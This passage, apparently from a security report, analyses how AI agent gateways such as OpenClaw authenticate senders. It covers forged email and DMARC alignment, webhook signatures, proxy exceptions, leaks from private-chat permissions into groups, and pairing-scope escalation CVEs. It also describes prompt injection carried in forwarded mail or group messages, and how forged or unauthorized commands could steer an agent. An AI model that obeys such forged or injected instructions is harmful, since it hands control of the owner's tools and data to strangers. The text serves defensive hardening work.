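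CERT/CC listed Microsoft as affected and seven of the 56 vendors as not affected. Most of the others had an unknown status, including Google, which had said it was planning changes. Fastmail, one of the seven, reported that it marks messages with ambiguous From lines for quarantine, although other signals sometimes outweighed the mark and those messages reached the inbox.

CERT/CC's note covers mail services and mail clients, not agents, but a gateway has the same weakness if it checks DMARC against one address and the allowlist against another. The simplest defence is to reject any message that does not have exactly one From address, as OpenClaw's email trigger does.

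An earlier CERT/CC note, from July 2024, described a related failure at companies that host mail for many domains. Some did not check which domains a logged-in customer was allowed to use, so one customer could send mail as another and pass DMARC. Relaxed alignment creates a similar risk within one organization, because someone who controls a single subdomain's DNS settings, such as a contractor who runs a marketing site, can send mail that passes DMARC for the main domain.

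CERT/CC suggested that senders who need stronger proof of identity use S/MIME or PGP to sign messages with a personal key. DMARC's designers decided against S/MIME partly because distributing keys across the whole internet is hard. That is less of a problem for an agent with one owner, who can install a single public key by hand. The gateway would still have to reject repeated commands, because a copy of an old signed command carries a valid signature.

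### What Mail Manus and AgentMail document

Mail Manus lets people give tasks to the Manus agent by email. According to Manus, each user gets a private address for the agent, and only mail from approved senders can start a task. A user can approve up to ten senders. The documentation does not describe how Manus verifies that a message came from an approved address, and does not mention SPF, DKIM or DMARC. Manus may well run these checks, but a customer cannot tell from the documentation what happens to a forged message.

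Anyone an approved sender copies in also joins the task automatically and can collaborate by email or in the app. Manus sends a confirmation email before complex tasks so that the user can cancel. If that email goes to the approved address, the real owner could notice a forged request, but only if they read it in time. The documentation does not state whether the task waits for an answer.

Manus also encourages users to forward mail automatically to special addresses, each with its own standing instructions. One of its examples forwards every message that has "Invoice" in the subject and a PDF attached. Any stranger can send such a message, and the user's filter will forward it. Automatic forwarding usually keeps the original From line, so it is unclear how these messages satisfy the approved-sender rule. Manus might recognize the forwarding account, or the user might have to approve the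 original senders. In the first case, a stranger can start a run without forging anything, although the user's instructions still define the task.

AgentMail, which provides mailboxes for agents, drops messages that explicitly fail SPF or DKIM, according to its *Why are my emails not showing up?*. If a message has no authentication results, AgentMail delivers it with the label "unauthenticated" and sends a separate event for it. A developer can therefore let the agent read such mail without treating it as a command.

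However, AgentMail ignores a DMARC failure if the From domain's policy is "none". If example.com had that policy, the forged message from ceo@example.com would pass SPF and DKIM for attacker.example, fail DMARC, and, by AgentMail's written rules, still arrive without the "unauthenticated" label. The same page states that SPF and DKIM prove the server may send for the domain in the From address, which is true only if the domains are aligned. AgentMail's software may be stricter than this description, but developers shouldn't treat a missing label as proof of who sent a message.

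### Forwarding, shared mailboxes and reassigned addresses

Automatic forwarding often breaks SPF, because the forwarding server is not on the original domain's list of permitted servers. DKIM usually still passes if the forwarder leaves the message unchanged, and DMARC needs only one aligned pass. AgentMail is stricter and drops a message that fails SPF even when DKIM passes. It sends no bounce, so an owner whose command was forwarded may not find out that the agent never received it.

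Mailing lists often add a footer or change the subject, which can invalidate the DKIM signature. To avoid DMARC failures, many lists replace the author's address in the From line with one of their own. The message then passes DMARC for the list's domain, so an operator who allowlists the list's address admits messages from everyone who can post to it. Engineers have tried for a decade to preserve the author's identity through forwarding, but Herr and Levine report that none of the methods is in wide use. According to its docs.rs page, the *mail-auth 0.12.0* library already supports DKIM2, a newer proposal that ties signatures to the envelope and to each forwarding step.

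When someone forwards an email by hand, the checks authenticate the forwarder, not the original author, who may be a stranger, so the text could still contain a prompt injection.

A shared mailbox such as finance@example.com has the same limitation as a shared chat account. An operator could let people ask questions from the shared address but require individual accounts for anything that moves money.

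A whole domain can change hands, just as a single address can be reassigned. If a company lets its domain expire, someone else can register it and recreate every address the company used. The new owner can then publish valid SPF, DKIM and DMARC records, so their email will pass those checks and match the old allowlist entries.

### How a signed webhook works

A hosted mailbox may deliver new mail to the gateway by webhook, as many chat platforms do with messages. The gateway then has to authenticate both the web request and the person named in it.

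Many platforms sign each request with a keyed hash, known as an HMAC. The platform and the gateway share a secret. For each event, the platform computes a short code from the secret, the current time and the exact body of the request:

signature = HMAC(secret, timestamp + body)

The webhook sender puts the timestamp and the signature in headers. The gateway recomputes the signature and rejects the request if the two differ. Changing even one character of the message makes the signature invalid, and nobody can produce a new one without the secret. The gateway also rejects old timestamps, typically after about five minutes, so that an attacker who captures a valid request cannot reuse it later. To block repeats within those minutes, it can store the IDs of events it has already handled.

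An HMAC signature protects the content of a request, so someone who captures the signature can only repeat the same request. Telegram's header instead carries a fixed secret, which anyone who sees it once can attach to a message of their own.

The gateway must calculate the hash from the body exactly as it arrived, because parsing and rewriting the data can change its spacing and therefore the hash. It must also do this before using anything in the message. The instructions for e2a, a service that passes email to agents, have developers check the signature before trusting any field.

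ZeptoClaw had a second flaw that shows why the order matters. According to *CVE-2026-32231* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, ZeptoClaw's general-purpose webhook took the sender's name from the body of the request and checked it against the allowlist. Authentication was optional and off by default, so anyone who could reach the address could claim to be an approved sender. GitHub's copy of the advisory adds that callers could also choose which conversation their message joined. The developers fixed this in 0.7.6 as well. The webhook flaw scored 8.2 and the email flaw 6.5, a difference due only to the email attack being rated harder.

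A password on the webhook would keep strangers out, but if several programs share it, each can still claim to be any sender. The gateway should give each caller its own credential and use that to identify the sender.

### Exceptions for local proxies

Suwansathit and colleagues counted ten webhook failures in OpenClaw, involving Slack, Discord, Matrix and the telephone services Twilio and Telnyx, among others. The Telnyx adapter had no signature check, and the Telegram adapter wrongly skipped its check. In several cases, developers had written an exception for requests coming through a proxy on the same machine.

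Many operators run the gateway on a home computer and use a tunnel or proxy to make it reachable from the internet. The proxy forwards each outside request locally, so it reaches the gateway as a connection from its own machine. If the code skips the signature check for local connections, it will also skip the check for every request that comes through the proxy, including a stranger's. The exception looks safe on a developer's laptop because only local programs can connect there.

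On Twilio, the exception was a documented option that OpenClaw's instructions described as "less secure". The developers probably added it because genuine requests may fail the signature check when they pass through a tunnel. Twilio's signature covers the web address that Twilio called, and a tunnel can change the address that the gateway sees. The maintainers removed the exception. OpenClaw's release notes record a similar fix for BlueBubbles, a program that relays iMessage conversations from a Mac.

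Suwansathit and colleagues describe the repairs as applying a keyed hash, HMAC-SHA256, to every request. That can't be right for every platform they name, because Twilio uses an older hash, and Telnyx and Discord sign with a private key that the gateway never holds. Suwansathit and colleagues also recommend a common interface for verifying webhooks, with tests that every adapter must pass. These tests could include a forged request sent through a local proxy. An operator can keep the Twilio check working behind a tunnel by configuring the gateway with its public address, so that it calculates the signature from the same address that Twilio used.

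## Permissions that leaked from private chats into groups

A stable ID shows which account gave an order, but not where that account is allowed to give orders. An operator may want to let a neighbour ask the agent about the calendar in a private chat but not direct it in the family group. OpenClaw has separate permission lists for private chats and groups. In March 2026, its maintainers disclosed flaws that made these permissions apply more widely than operators had intended.

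### Who may write to the agent in private

OpenClaw has four policies for private chats, which its documentation calls direct messages or DMs:

| Policy | What happens when a stranger writes |
|---|---|
| `pairing` (default) | The bot replies with a code and does not process the message unless the operator approves the sender |
| `allowlist` | The bot ignores the message and sends no code |
| `open` | The agent acts on the message, provided the allowlist contains an asterisk |
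| `disabled` | The bot ignores the message, as it does every private message |

An operator can't open the bot to everyone by changing a single word, because the asterisk is also required. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, if a configuration combines `open` with a list of particular people, the program admits only those people.

A pairing code has eight capital letters and digits, excluding look-alikes such as O and 0, and expires after an hour. Each bot account can have at most three pending requests, and OpenClaw ignores any more until a place opens. Three strangers can therefore block a friend's request for up to an hour unless the operator clears the queue.

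Suppose Ben messages the bot, receives a code and reads it to the operator over the phone. If the code matches a pending request, the operator knows that the person on the phone can read messages sent to the account that made the request. The operator also recognizes Ben's voice, so the code links Ben to that account's ID. Ben never types the code into the chat, so it does not work like a password. Someone who overheard it could at most get Ben's account approved.

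The main danger is that the operator approves the wrong request. OpenClaw's browser panel shows each pending request with the sender's ID and profile details next to an Approve button, so an operator can approve "Ben" without anyone giving them a code. The operator is then relying on a display name that any stranger could have chosen. Even a carefully checked code does not show who will hold the account next month or what the account holder should be allowed to do.

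Approving a sender's code can grant more than private access. If the operator has not named a command owner, approving a code from the command line gives that role to the sender, who can then change the configuration and approve shell commands. Operators who add their own ID to the private allowlist have not named themselves owner, so if the first code they approve belongs to someone else, that person becomes the owner. The browser panel instead offers ownership as a separate checkbox, and later approvals never add owners.

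According to GitLab (2026), if a person was approved on one of the operator's bot accounts, OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.26 could also accept them on another. OpenClaw now records each approval for one platform and one bot account.

### Who may start the agent in a group

The group policy can be `disabled`, `allowlist` or `open`, and `allowlist` is the default. OpenClaw's *Groups* gives the order of the checks for a group message:

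1. **Policy.** Under `disabled`, the program drops the message. Under `open`, it skips the allowlists.
2. **Allowlists.** One list names the groups where the agent may act, and another names the people who may start it there.
3. **Mention.** Unless the operator has changed the default, the message must address the agent.

If a message passes the first two checks but does not mention the agent, it does not start a run. OpenClaw may still keep the message and show it to the model as background when someone later starts a run.

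Mention gating keeps the agent from answering every remark in a busy chat. It doesn't control who can instruct the agent, because anyone who can post in the group can type the agent's name. On several platforms, a reply to one of the bot's messages also counts as a mention, and OpenClaw enforces mention gating only where it can detect mentions. An owner can switch it off for a group by typing "/activation always", and for this command OpenClaw also counts people on the platform's ordinary private-chat allowlist as owners.

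### Approved in private, accepted in groups

GitHub's *OpenClaw DM pairing-store identities could satisfy group allowlist authorization* (2026) describes the first flaw, GHSA-jv6r-27ww-4gw4. OpenClaw could let people start the agent in a group even though the operator had approved them only for private chat.

For example, an operator with account ID 1001 has put that ID on both lists in the configuration. The operator has also put Chloe, 3003, on the group list and has approved Ben, 2002, by pairing code. The program then arrived at these results:

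| Where the message arrives | Accepted before the repair | Accepted after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Private chat | 1001, 2002 | 1001, 2002 |
| Group | 1001, 3003, **2002** | 1001, 3003 |

Ben could therefore direct the agent in any permitted group he belonged to, although the operator had never listed him for groups. A second advisory, GitHub's *OpenClaw has a BlueBubbles group allowlist mismatch via DM pairing-store fallback* (2026, GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm), covers the same fault in the BlueBubbles adapter for iMessage. The fault affected reactions as well as messages, since OpenClaw also accepts reactions as incoming events. GitHub's *OpenClaw has Signal group allowlist authorization bypass via DM pairing-store leakage* (2026) reports the same leak on Signal.

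OpenClaw fixed this in *fix(security): keep DM pairing allowlists out of group auth*. A shared function had added pairing approvals to both the private-chat and group lists, and the adapters for Mattermost and LINE, a messaging app popular in Japan, had the same mistake in their own code. As with Telegram usernames, some tests expected the faulty result. Four tests checked that a person approved by pairing appeared on the group list, and the maintainers reversed all four.

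The shared function made the leak easier to repair, though it had not prevented it. The maintainers wrote a separate function for groups that does not take pairing approvals as input, so it cannot add them by accident. For BlueBubbles, they also describe moving the code that builds the lists out of the adapters, testing messages and reactions on several platforms, and adding an automated check that rejects new code with the same leak. The repairs appeared in version 2026.2.26.

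By design, some private-chat permissions still carry over into groups. If the operator leaves the group list empty, OpenClaw uses the private list in the configuration instead. So if the operator had typed Ben's ID into that list rather than approving his code, Ben would still be accepted in groups. An operator can avoid this by always filling in the group list.

The maintainers call the BlueBubbles flaw an authorization inconsistency that gives Ben no new power over the host, since he could already use the agent in private. That is fair if the agent has the same tools everywhere, or fewer in groups, but less convincing if an operations group has extra tools, which Ben could then use. Published severity scores reflect this uncertainty. NIST's *CVE-2026-32006 Detail* (2026) shows 2.3 out of 10 for the BlueBubbles flaw, while GitHub's *LINE group allowlist scope mismatch with DM pairing-store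 entries* (2026) gives 7.1 for the same leak on LINE, under a different version of the scoring system.

### A channel on a list of people

The other flaw, GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759, affected `commands.allowFrom`, an optional list of people who may use slash commands. GitHub's *OpenClaw's commands.allowFrom sender authorization accepted conversation identifiers via ctx.From* (2026) traces it to the "From" field, which identifies the sender in some private chats but the conversation in a group. OpenClaw collected several possible sender identifiers for each message, always including this field, and accepted the message if any of them was on the list.

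Suppose a Discord operator's allowlist contains account 1001 and `channel:555`. Mia, whose account ID is 4004, types a slash command in that channel. The old code checked both 4004 and `channel:555` against the list and accepted the command because the channel matched. It would have accepted the command from anyone else who could post there.

The flaw affected only operators who had put a conversation on the list. Some may have wanted to authorize the whole channel, which is what the old code did. Others may have meant only that listed people could use commands in that channel, and for them the old code granted much broader access than they intended. Since version 2026.2.23, OpenClaw uses the "From" field only if the message has no other sender information and the value does not look like a conversation ID.

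A related flaw in the Microsoft Teams plugin involved two settings instead of one field. According to OSV's *Sender Allowlist Bypass in Microsoft Teams Plugin via Route Allowlist Configuration* (2026), unauthorized senders could get past the checks if the operator had listed a team or channel but left the list of group senders empty. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.3.8.

A gateway should check the person and the conversation separately and require both to pass. Ben was an approved person in a conversation where he had no approval, while Mia was in a listed conversation but had not been approved herself. Developers can make such mix-ups less likely by storing person IDs and conversation IDs in separate lists. OpenClaw does not do this everywhere. On Signal, its list of permitted group senders can contain either a person's ID or a group's ID, and an operator who enters a group's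 ID should expect it to cover whoever is in the group.

### Changing members and shared history

A group's ID stays the same when its members change. *MIMI Room Policy* (2025), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, notes that moderators or existing members usually control who belongs to a room, and that some rooms admit anyone who is not banned. If an operator authorizes a whole group, whoever controls its membership also controls who can command the agent, and the operator may not notice new members. If the operator authorizes individual IDs instead, new members do not gain access automatically, but the operator has to remove people who leave. OpenClaw lets operators define a named set of senders once and refer to it from several lists, so they can remove a person in one place.

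The agent can also keep its memory of a group after the members change. By default, OpenClaw never resets a group's session automatically, so a newcomer could ask the agent about a discussion from last month, even on a platform that hides old messages from new members. Operators can set group sessions to reset after a period of inactivity. OpenClaw's *Session management* gives two hours as an example.

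The shared session for private chats creates almost the opposite problem. It suits a single owner, who can start a conversation on Telegram and continue it on WhatsApp. But OpenClaw's default settings also let the owner admit other people by approving a pairing code, and those people join the same session. Once the owner approves Ben's code, Ben can ask what the owner discussed that morning. OpenClaw's documentation warns about this and recommends the `per-channel-peer` setting, which creates a separate session for each sender on each platform. OpenClaw's security audit also recommends separate sessions if it detects several people sending private messages.

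Session isolation controls which history the model receives with a message, not what the sender can do. According to OpenClaw, an unsandboxed agent with tools can by default list, read and search every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts. From his own isolated session, Ben could ask the agent to look up the owner's transcripts. The operator can restrict those session tools, but an agent with an unsandboxed shell could presumably still open the database file that holds the transcripts. OpenClaw also warns that an agent with the message tool can by default write to other conversations and other platforms.

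Operators can also deliberately remove the separation between private and group chats. One setting routes a team room into the agent's main session, so the agent remembers both together. This is convenient for a small team, but anyone in the room who can start the agent can then ask about the owner's private chats.

### Whether to refuse commands in groups

A cautious operator could refuse all commands in groups, a rule that is easy to remember and to check. Under the `disabled` policy, Ben's approval would have had no effect outside private chat, and OpenClaw would have dropped Mia's message before it reached the faulty comparison.

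OpenClaw's maintainers instead advise operators to set group access based on who is in the room, not the type of chat. They consider `open`, which lets any member start the agent, reasonable for a private room of trusted colleagues, relatives or friends.

If the operator would put every group member on the allowlist anyway, maintaining the list by hand adds work without excluding anyone. Refusing group commands also achieves little if the same people can command the agent in private. The group even has an advantage over private chats, because everyone can see what a colleague told the agent to do.

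The argument holds only while the membership stays the same. Before opening a room, an operator should ask who can add members and whether the agent's tools would be safe with anyone those people might invite. The operator should also test what the agent does in a second group, because OpenClaw applies its group policy to a whole platform. Its documentation describes `open` as bypassing the allowlists, so a setting meant for one trusted room could apply in others. On a few workplace platforms, such as ClickClack, OpenClaw trusts every member of the workspace by default.

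For rooms where strangers can join or post, the maintainers recommend keeping sender allowlists or mention gating. Offering mention gating as an alternative is bad advice when the agent has powerful tools. Such an agent needs the allowlist, because a stranger can satisfy mention gating by typing the agent's name.

It makes more sense to set a group's permissions by class of command. A total ban is stricter than most groups need, and opening all of an agent's tools to a room is safe in fewer cases than the maintainers' advice suggests. Members of a trusted room can ask questions and look things up, while shell commands and configuration changes require a named account. OpenClaw can enforce much of this in code. In one example from its documentation, a Telegram group has no shell or file tools, but one account ID can still use the shell. An operator can also run all group sessions in a sandbox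 and leave private chats on the host.

The owner should still prefer private chat for shell commands, because a run started in a group can include other members' text, which could contain a prompt injection.

### One gateway for people who trust each other

OpenClaw's maintainers treat one gateway as one trust boundary, so none of these settings is meant to protect a gateway's users from each other. Their earlier guidance assumed a single person with a personal assistant. The newer guidance also covers a team whose members trust each other, and counts group chats as a supported use. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, each of which should have its own credentials and ideally its own machine or operating-system account.

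This position lets the maintainers close reports of missing per-user authorization that treat a session identifier as proof of permission. They did fix the leak from private chats into groups, because it broke a restriction that operators had explicitly set, which suggests the position is more than an excuse. It also matches how the software works, since anyone who can use an unsandboxed shell can edit the lists.

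Each member of a team that shares an agent should be someone who could be trusted with a login on the agent's machine and with everything its accounts can open. Five engineers who already administer the same servers could share a gateway with little change in what each can do. If the finance department connects that gateway to payroll, the engineers may be able to reach salary records through the agent, even from a different chat room. A contractor who needs one repository should have a separate agent with access to that repository only.

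Lists remain useful inside a trusting team because colleagues can make mistakes and a thief can take over a colleague's chat account. Limiting which accounts can run shell commands reduces the number that would be useful to a thief.

OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes an experimental tool for organizations that serve several customers. It runs a complete copy of the program for each customer, with its own container, credentials, files and chat accounts, so two customers cannot share one Slack or Telegram bot. The maintainers suggest stronger containers or virtual machines for riskier work, and separate machines for customers who are hostile to each other. Customers on the same machine must still trust its administrator, who can read all their data.

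## Slack slash commands, pairing rights and the separation of roles

Someone who is allowed to talk to an agent should not automatically be able to reconfigure it. A bakery might let everyone in its Slack workspace ask the agent about deliveries but reserve slash commands for the owner. Until February 2026, an OpenClaw operator who let everyone message the bot privately on Slack also gave everyone access to its slash commands.

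According to OSV's *GHSA-v773-r54f-q32w* (2026), the flaw affected every release up to 2026.2.13 if the operator had set the Slack policy for private messages to `open`. Any workspace member who could message the bot could run privileged commands, even if the operator had restricted those commands with an allowlist. The advisory rates the flaw 4.8 out of 10. GCVE (2026) shows that CISA had recorded no exploitation as of March 10.

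### A permission that started as "true"

OpenClaw handled Slack slash commands in separate code from ordinary Slack messages. That code used a variable, `commandAuthorized`, to record whether the sender was allowed to give each command. OpenClaw's *fix(slack): gate DM slash command authorization* shows that this variable started as true. In a direct message under the `open` policy, no later step checked the sender against the allowlist, so the variable stayed true for everyone.

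In the repaired version, the variable starts as false, and the code checks the allowlist for the sender's ID before changing it. The maintainers added a test in which the list holds only the owner and a stranger sends a slash command privately. The test passes if OpenClaw forwards the stranger's message marked as unauthorized. Strangers can therefore still chat, and later code decides which commands need authorization.

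The fix includes a code comment with an instruction to keep this check aligned with the one for ordinary Slack messages, but the comment can't enforce this, and Slack also delivers events in other ways. In March, GitLab's *GHSA-x2ff-j5c2-ggpr* (2026) described a similar gap in interactive events, such as button presses and submitted forms. In some shared workspaces, OpenClaw accepted these events before it had fully checked the sender, so an unauthorized member could add text to an active session.

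The repair also depends on what the allowlist contains. OpenClaw now admits strangers under `open` only if the list includes an asterisk, and it warns that an asterisk leaves slash commands effectively open on that platform too. The new test did not expose this problem because its list named only the owner. An operator who opens private messages today should therefore also fill in `commands.allowFrom`, the separate list for commands. OpenClaw's *Configuration* reference on chat commands says that this list, once set, is the only source of authorization for commands. The maintainers had added it so that operators could restrict commands "while keeping chat open to others", according to OpenClaw's *Commands*.

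### How an agent gets its first owner

OpenClaw reserves some commands for owners, who are named in a third list, `commands.ownerAllowFrom`. Owners can update the program, restart the gateway, change its configuration and approve shell commands.

Whoever controls the gateway's machine has to appoint the first owner, because nobody in the chat has that authority yet. They can do this by accident, since approving the first pairing code from the command line also makes the sender an owner.

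The setup wizard avoids the problem by setting ownership separately from chat access. According to OpenClaw, the operator enters a personal user ID and confirms that this account may administer the installation. The wizard doesn't promote people from an existing allowlist or replace an existing owner. It also works when private messages are off, so a team that uses the agent only in a Discord server can still have an owner. The repair command, `openclaw doctor`, warns if there is no owner.

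Owner status doesn't admit an account to a chat, so the operator still has to list the owner's account wherever it should be able to start the agent. An allowed sender who tries an owner-only command receives a refusal that includes the exact configuration command for becoming an owner. Running that command requires access to the gateway's machine, which is a real barrier for most senders but a weak one for anyone whose messages start an agent with an unsandboxed shell there.

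GitLab's *GHSA-c28g-vh7m-fm7v* (2026) describes another flaw that could arise when the operator had named no owner. It affected platforms whose plugins required the owner's identity for owner-only commands. If the platform's allowlist contained an asterisk, OpenClaw also applied the asterisk to the owner check, so anyone who could talk to the bot could pass that check for commands such as `/config` and `/debug`. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.4.21. The flaw did not unlock owner-only tools, and both commands are off by default, which helps explain its severity score of 4.3.

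According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53854* (2026), OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.25 could carry an asterisk in the owner list over from one channel to internal and web chat commands. There is rarely a good reason to put an asterisk in an owner list.

### Chat commands that hand out device access

OpenClaw also uses the word "pairing" for connecting a phone or computer to the gateway as a trusted device. An authorized person types `/pair` in a chat, and the bot returns a setup code containing the gateway's address and a single-use token, which expires after ten minutes in current versions. Over an encrypted connection, the phone receives administrative rights by default, but the person who creates the code can choose limited access instead.

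Before version 2026.5.4, OpenClaw let people who were not owners issue pairing codes. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026), it offered `/pair` alongside its ordinary chat commands and did not check whether the sender was an owner or had pairing or administrative rights. The sender still needed the operator's permission to use commands. Miggo's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* explains that such a person could enroll a device before the code expired, and the device would then hold persistent credentials. Someone allowed to use only a few chat commands could thus gain lasting access to the gateway. OSV's *CVE-2026-32905* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.7.

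The other pairing flaw, described in Averlon's *GHSA-hf68-49fm-59cq*, let someone with pairing rights approve a device that asked for more authority than the approver had, up to full administration. OpenClaw divides a connected device's authority into permissions called scopes, including `operator.read`, `operator.write`, `operator.pairing` and `operator.admin`, and someone with the pairing scope can approve new devices without being an administrator. The maintainers fixed the flaw in the gateway's main approval method in version 2026.3.22.

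The chat command `/pair approve` reached the same approval code by another route. The primary advisory is GHSA-hc5h-pmr3-3497, also catalogued as CVE-2026-33579. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026), which reproduces the advisory's central finding, reports that the command did not pass the caller's scopes to the approval check. The approval still went through, so the check evidently did not reject requests with missing scopes. The advisory's title, as given in GCVE's *GHSA-hc5h-pmr3-3497*, says the command "reopened" the earlier escalation. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.3.28.

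OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) gives this flaw a critical score of 9.4. According to Claw Times, Ars Technica advised all OpenClaw users on April 3 to assume their systems were compromised. The maintainers take a narrower view of flaws in this part of the program. Their advisory on a related pairing flaw, in GitLab's *CVE-2026-42426* (2026), describes OpenClaw as a "user-controlled local assistant" and does not assume that it keeps customers separate.

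On that view, the practical risk depends on who is already connected to the gateway. If the only connected devices are one person's phone and laptop, and both have full rights, neither has any further rights to gain. A team had a serious problem if it gave a junior colleague the pairing scope in the belief that this didn't allow administrative access. The blanket advice to assume compromise went too far for the single user, but the team should have reviewed its list of approved devices, because installing the update doesn't show whether an earlier approval was legitimate.

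### Nobody may grant authority they lack

OpenClaw's documentation now states the rule that the approval flaws broke. According to OpenClaw, someone who approves an operator device can create or preserve only scopes that they already hold. If *A* is the set of permissions the approver has and *R* is the set the new device requests, the gateway should approve only when

*R* ⊆ *A*, and *A* includes the right to approve devices.

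For example, an approver with the scopes {pairing, read} can admit a phone that requests {read}. If the phone requests {read, admin}, the gateway must refuse, because the approver doesn't have admin. If the gateway receives no value for *A*, it should treat *A* as empty and refuse.

The same rule has to cover every command that gives someone access. GitLab also lists a flaw in `/allowlist`, which adds and removes permitted senders. Unlike comparable commands, `/allowlist` did not require administrative rights, so a caller with only the write scope could make lasting changes to who could use the agent. The related pairing flaw involved nodes, devices on which the agent can run commands. OpenClaw accepted the write scope for approving a node, when it should have required the pairing scope and, if the node could execute shell commands, administrative rights.

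According to OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, the scopes required to approve a node in the current version depend on the commands the node offers. Approving a node with no commands requires only the pairing scope, while approving one with commands that don't execute programs also requires the write scope. This is better than a fixed requirement for pairing because the danger depends on what the new device can do.

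The rule does not limit how long a grant lasts. An administrator can legitimately approve a second administrator's phone and then leave the company. An operator who removes the departed administrator's account should also review the devices and senders that administrator approved.

### Command classes defined by consequence

Older chat bots already restricted commands according to their effects. Red-DiscordBot's *Permissions* documentation describes default restrictions of this kind for a bot that manages Discord communities. Server staff can adjust many of them, but nobody can loosen the restrictions on owner-only commands.

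For an agent, five classes cover most requests:

| Command class | Consequence | Examples from OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Returns information and changes nothing | `/status`, `/whoami` |
| Acting | Changes something through the agent's tools | `/bash`, which runs a shell command |
| Configuring | Changes what people or the agent can do later | `/config set`, `/allowlist add`, `/pair` |
| Approving | Releases an action that is waiting for permission | `/approve` |
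| Stopping | Ends a run | `/stop` |

A command's name may not show which class it belongs to. `/config show` only returns text, but the text may contain secrets, so OpenClaw reserves the whole command for owners. A scheduled job continues after the conversation ends, and creating one should count as configuring, not as an ordinary action, if the job can outlast its author's permission. `/pair approve` both releases a waiting request and changes who has access. A command that falls into two classes like this should require the authority for both.

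The code for `/send` accepted too broad a class of sender. The command changes whether a session delivers messages, and OpenClaw's documentation reserved it for owners. OSV's *GHSA-39mp-545q-w789* explains that the program checked separately whether a sender could use commands and whether that sender was an owner. `/send` worked even for senders who passed the first check but failed the second.

Developers also need a rule for commands that nobody has classified. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* describes a good one for the gateway's API, which is to reject any call to a method that has no assigned scope. If the gateway allowed these calls by default, a developer who forgot to assign a scope would open the new command to everyone.

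### Six messages to one agent

Suppose the bakery's agent can read orders, change the delivery calendar, and email suppliers. Nadia owns the business and runs the gateway. She recognizes four Slack accounts by their member IDs, shortened here:

| Account | Person | Role |
|---|---|---|
| U01 | Nadia | Owner |
| U02 | Omar, who manages deliveries | Operator |
| U03 | Priya, who manages orders | Operator |
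| U04 | Tom, who works at weekends | Guest |

She then decides what each role may do:

| Command class | Owner | Operator | Guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Everything | Everything except the configuration | Orders and delivery times |
| Acting | Yes | Yes, but deletions need the owner's approval | No |
| Configuring | In private chat only | No | No |
| Approving | In private chat only | No | No |
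| Stopping | Any run | Any run | Runs that the guest started |

All six of the following messages come from genuine accounts on the allowlist.

1. Tom asks in the staff channel when tomorrow's flour will arrive. This is reading, and guests may see delivery times, so the agent answers.
2. Tom asks the agent to move the delivery to Thursday. The information is on the same calendar, but changing it is acting, so the gateway refuses.
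3. Priya asks the agent to delete last year's cancelled orders. Operators may act, but this is a deletion, so the gateway holds it and asks Nadia.
4. Omar tries to help by sending the command that approves Priya's deletion. Approving is a separate class that operators don't have. The deletion keeps waiting, as it would if Priya tried to approve it herself.
5. Nadia types a `/config` command in the staff channel to give a new baker access. Her role covers this, but the conversation does not, so she has to repeat it in private.
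6. Omar writes to the agent privately, in ordinary words, and asks it to start taking requests from his brother. This is configuring, and the gateway should refuse it.

The last message is harder to refuse than the others. It contains no slash command, so the gateway cannot check it against the table before the model reads it.

### The same request in ordinary words

Omar wants the kind of change that `/config set` makes, but only a model can work that out from his wording. If roles apply only to slash commands, he bypasses them without meaning to.

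A refused command can also reach the model. OpenClaw's *Slash commands* explains that the program silently ignores an unauthorized message that consists only of a command. If the unauthorized sender puts the command inside a longer message, OpenClaw treats it as plain text, and the model reads it with the rest of the message. Commands for skills, which are packaged instructions for particular jobs, normally go to the model even when the sender is authorized, so a slash at the start of a message does not guarantee that code will handle the rest.

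A flaw in OpenClaw came from the same weakness. Vulners' *OpenClaw's authorization mismatch allowed write-scope agent runs to reach owner-only tools* describes callers who had permission to send work to the agent but not to administer the gateway. The gateway limited what these callers could do directly, but the agent runs they started had fewer limits and could reach the tools for gateway administration and scheduled jobs, which OpenClaw meant to reserve for owners.

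For free text, the role check therefore has to run when the model requests a tool. In Omar's case, that tool might add an account to the allowlist, and the gateway will refuse the call even if the model misinterprets or accepts his request. Telling the model to refuse such requests is still useful because it can then explain the refusal politely, but enforcement shouldn't depend on that instruction.

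### Limiting tools by sender

OpenClaw's `toolsBySender` setting can apply different tool limits to different senders. Its *Configuration* reference on tool policy shows entries for particular accounts and an asterisk for everyone else. Nadia could write an entry for Tom's member ID that withholds the shell and file tools. The sender's ID comes from the Slack adapter, so Tom can't change his limits by claiming in a message to be Nadia.

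The program looks for a match in a fixed order, from an account on a named platform down to the asterisk. An operator can therefore restrict everyone and then write an exception for one account, but an entry for Tom should repeat any general restrictions that still apply to him. If several agents run on one gateway, an entry for one agent overrides the general entry for the same sender even when the new entry is empty, so an empty entry can remove a guest's restrictions.

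Denying tools one by one is easy to get wrong. In OpenClaw, allowing `write` also allows `apply_patch`, which edits files, for compatible models, but denying `write` does not deny `apply_patch`. To prevent all changes to files, an operator has to deny the entire group of file tools or list every tool that can change one. Even then, the agent may have other tools that can do more than their names suggest, such as those for scheduling jobs or sending work to another session. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* recommends denying four of these by default for agents that handle untrusted content.

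`toolsBySender` also controls access to whole tools, while command classes often divide one tool into several uses. Tom should be able to read the delivery calendar but not change it. That works if the calendar plugin has separate tools for reading and writing. If a single tool does both, Nadia must give Tom too much access or too little. The shell tool is an extreme case, because listing files and deleting them are both shell commands.

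OpenClaw has a finer control, `gatewayPolicy`, which can permit some actions of a tool and not others. It checks the action immediately before the tool runs, so an extension can't turn a permitted request into a forbidden one at the last moment. However, it applies to the whole gateway, including the owner's conversations. Nadia could use it to remove an action that nobody should ask the agent to perform, but not to give Tom and Omar different permissions.

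OpenClaw's chat settings can't express parts of the bakery's permission table. `commands.allowFrom` is a single list for the ordinary commands, so leaving Tom off it also takes away his `/stop`. OpenClaw can block configuration changes from an entire platform, but that setting can't treat Nadia's private chat and the staff channel differently. Nadia would have to simplify the table or write additional checks.

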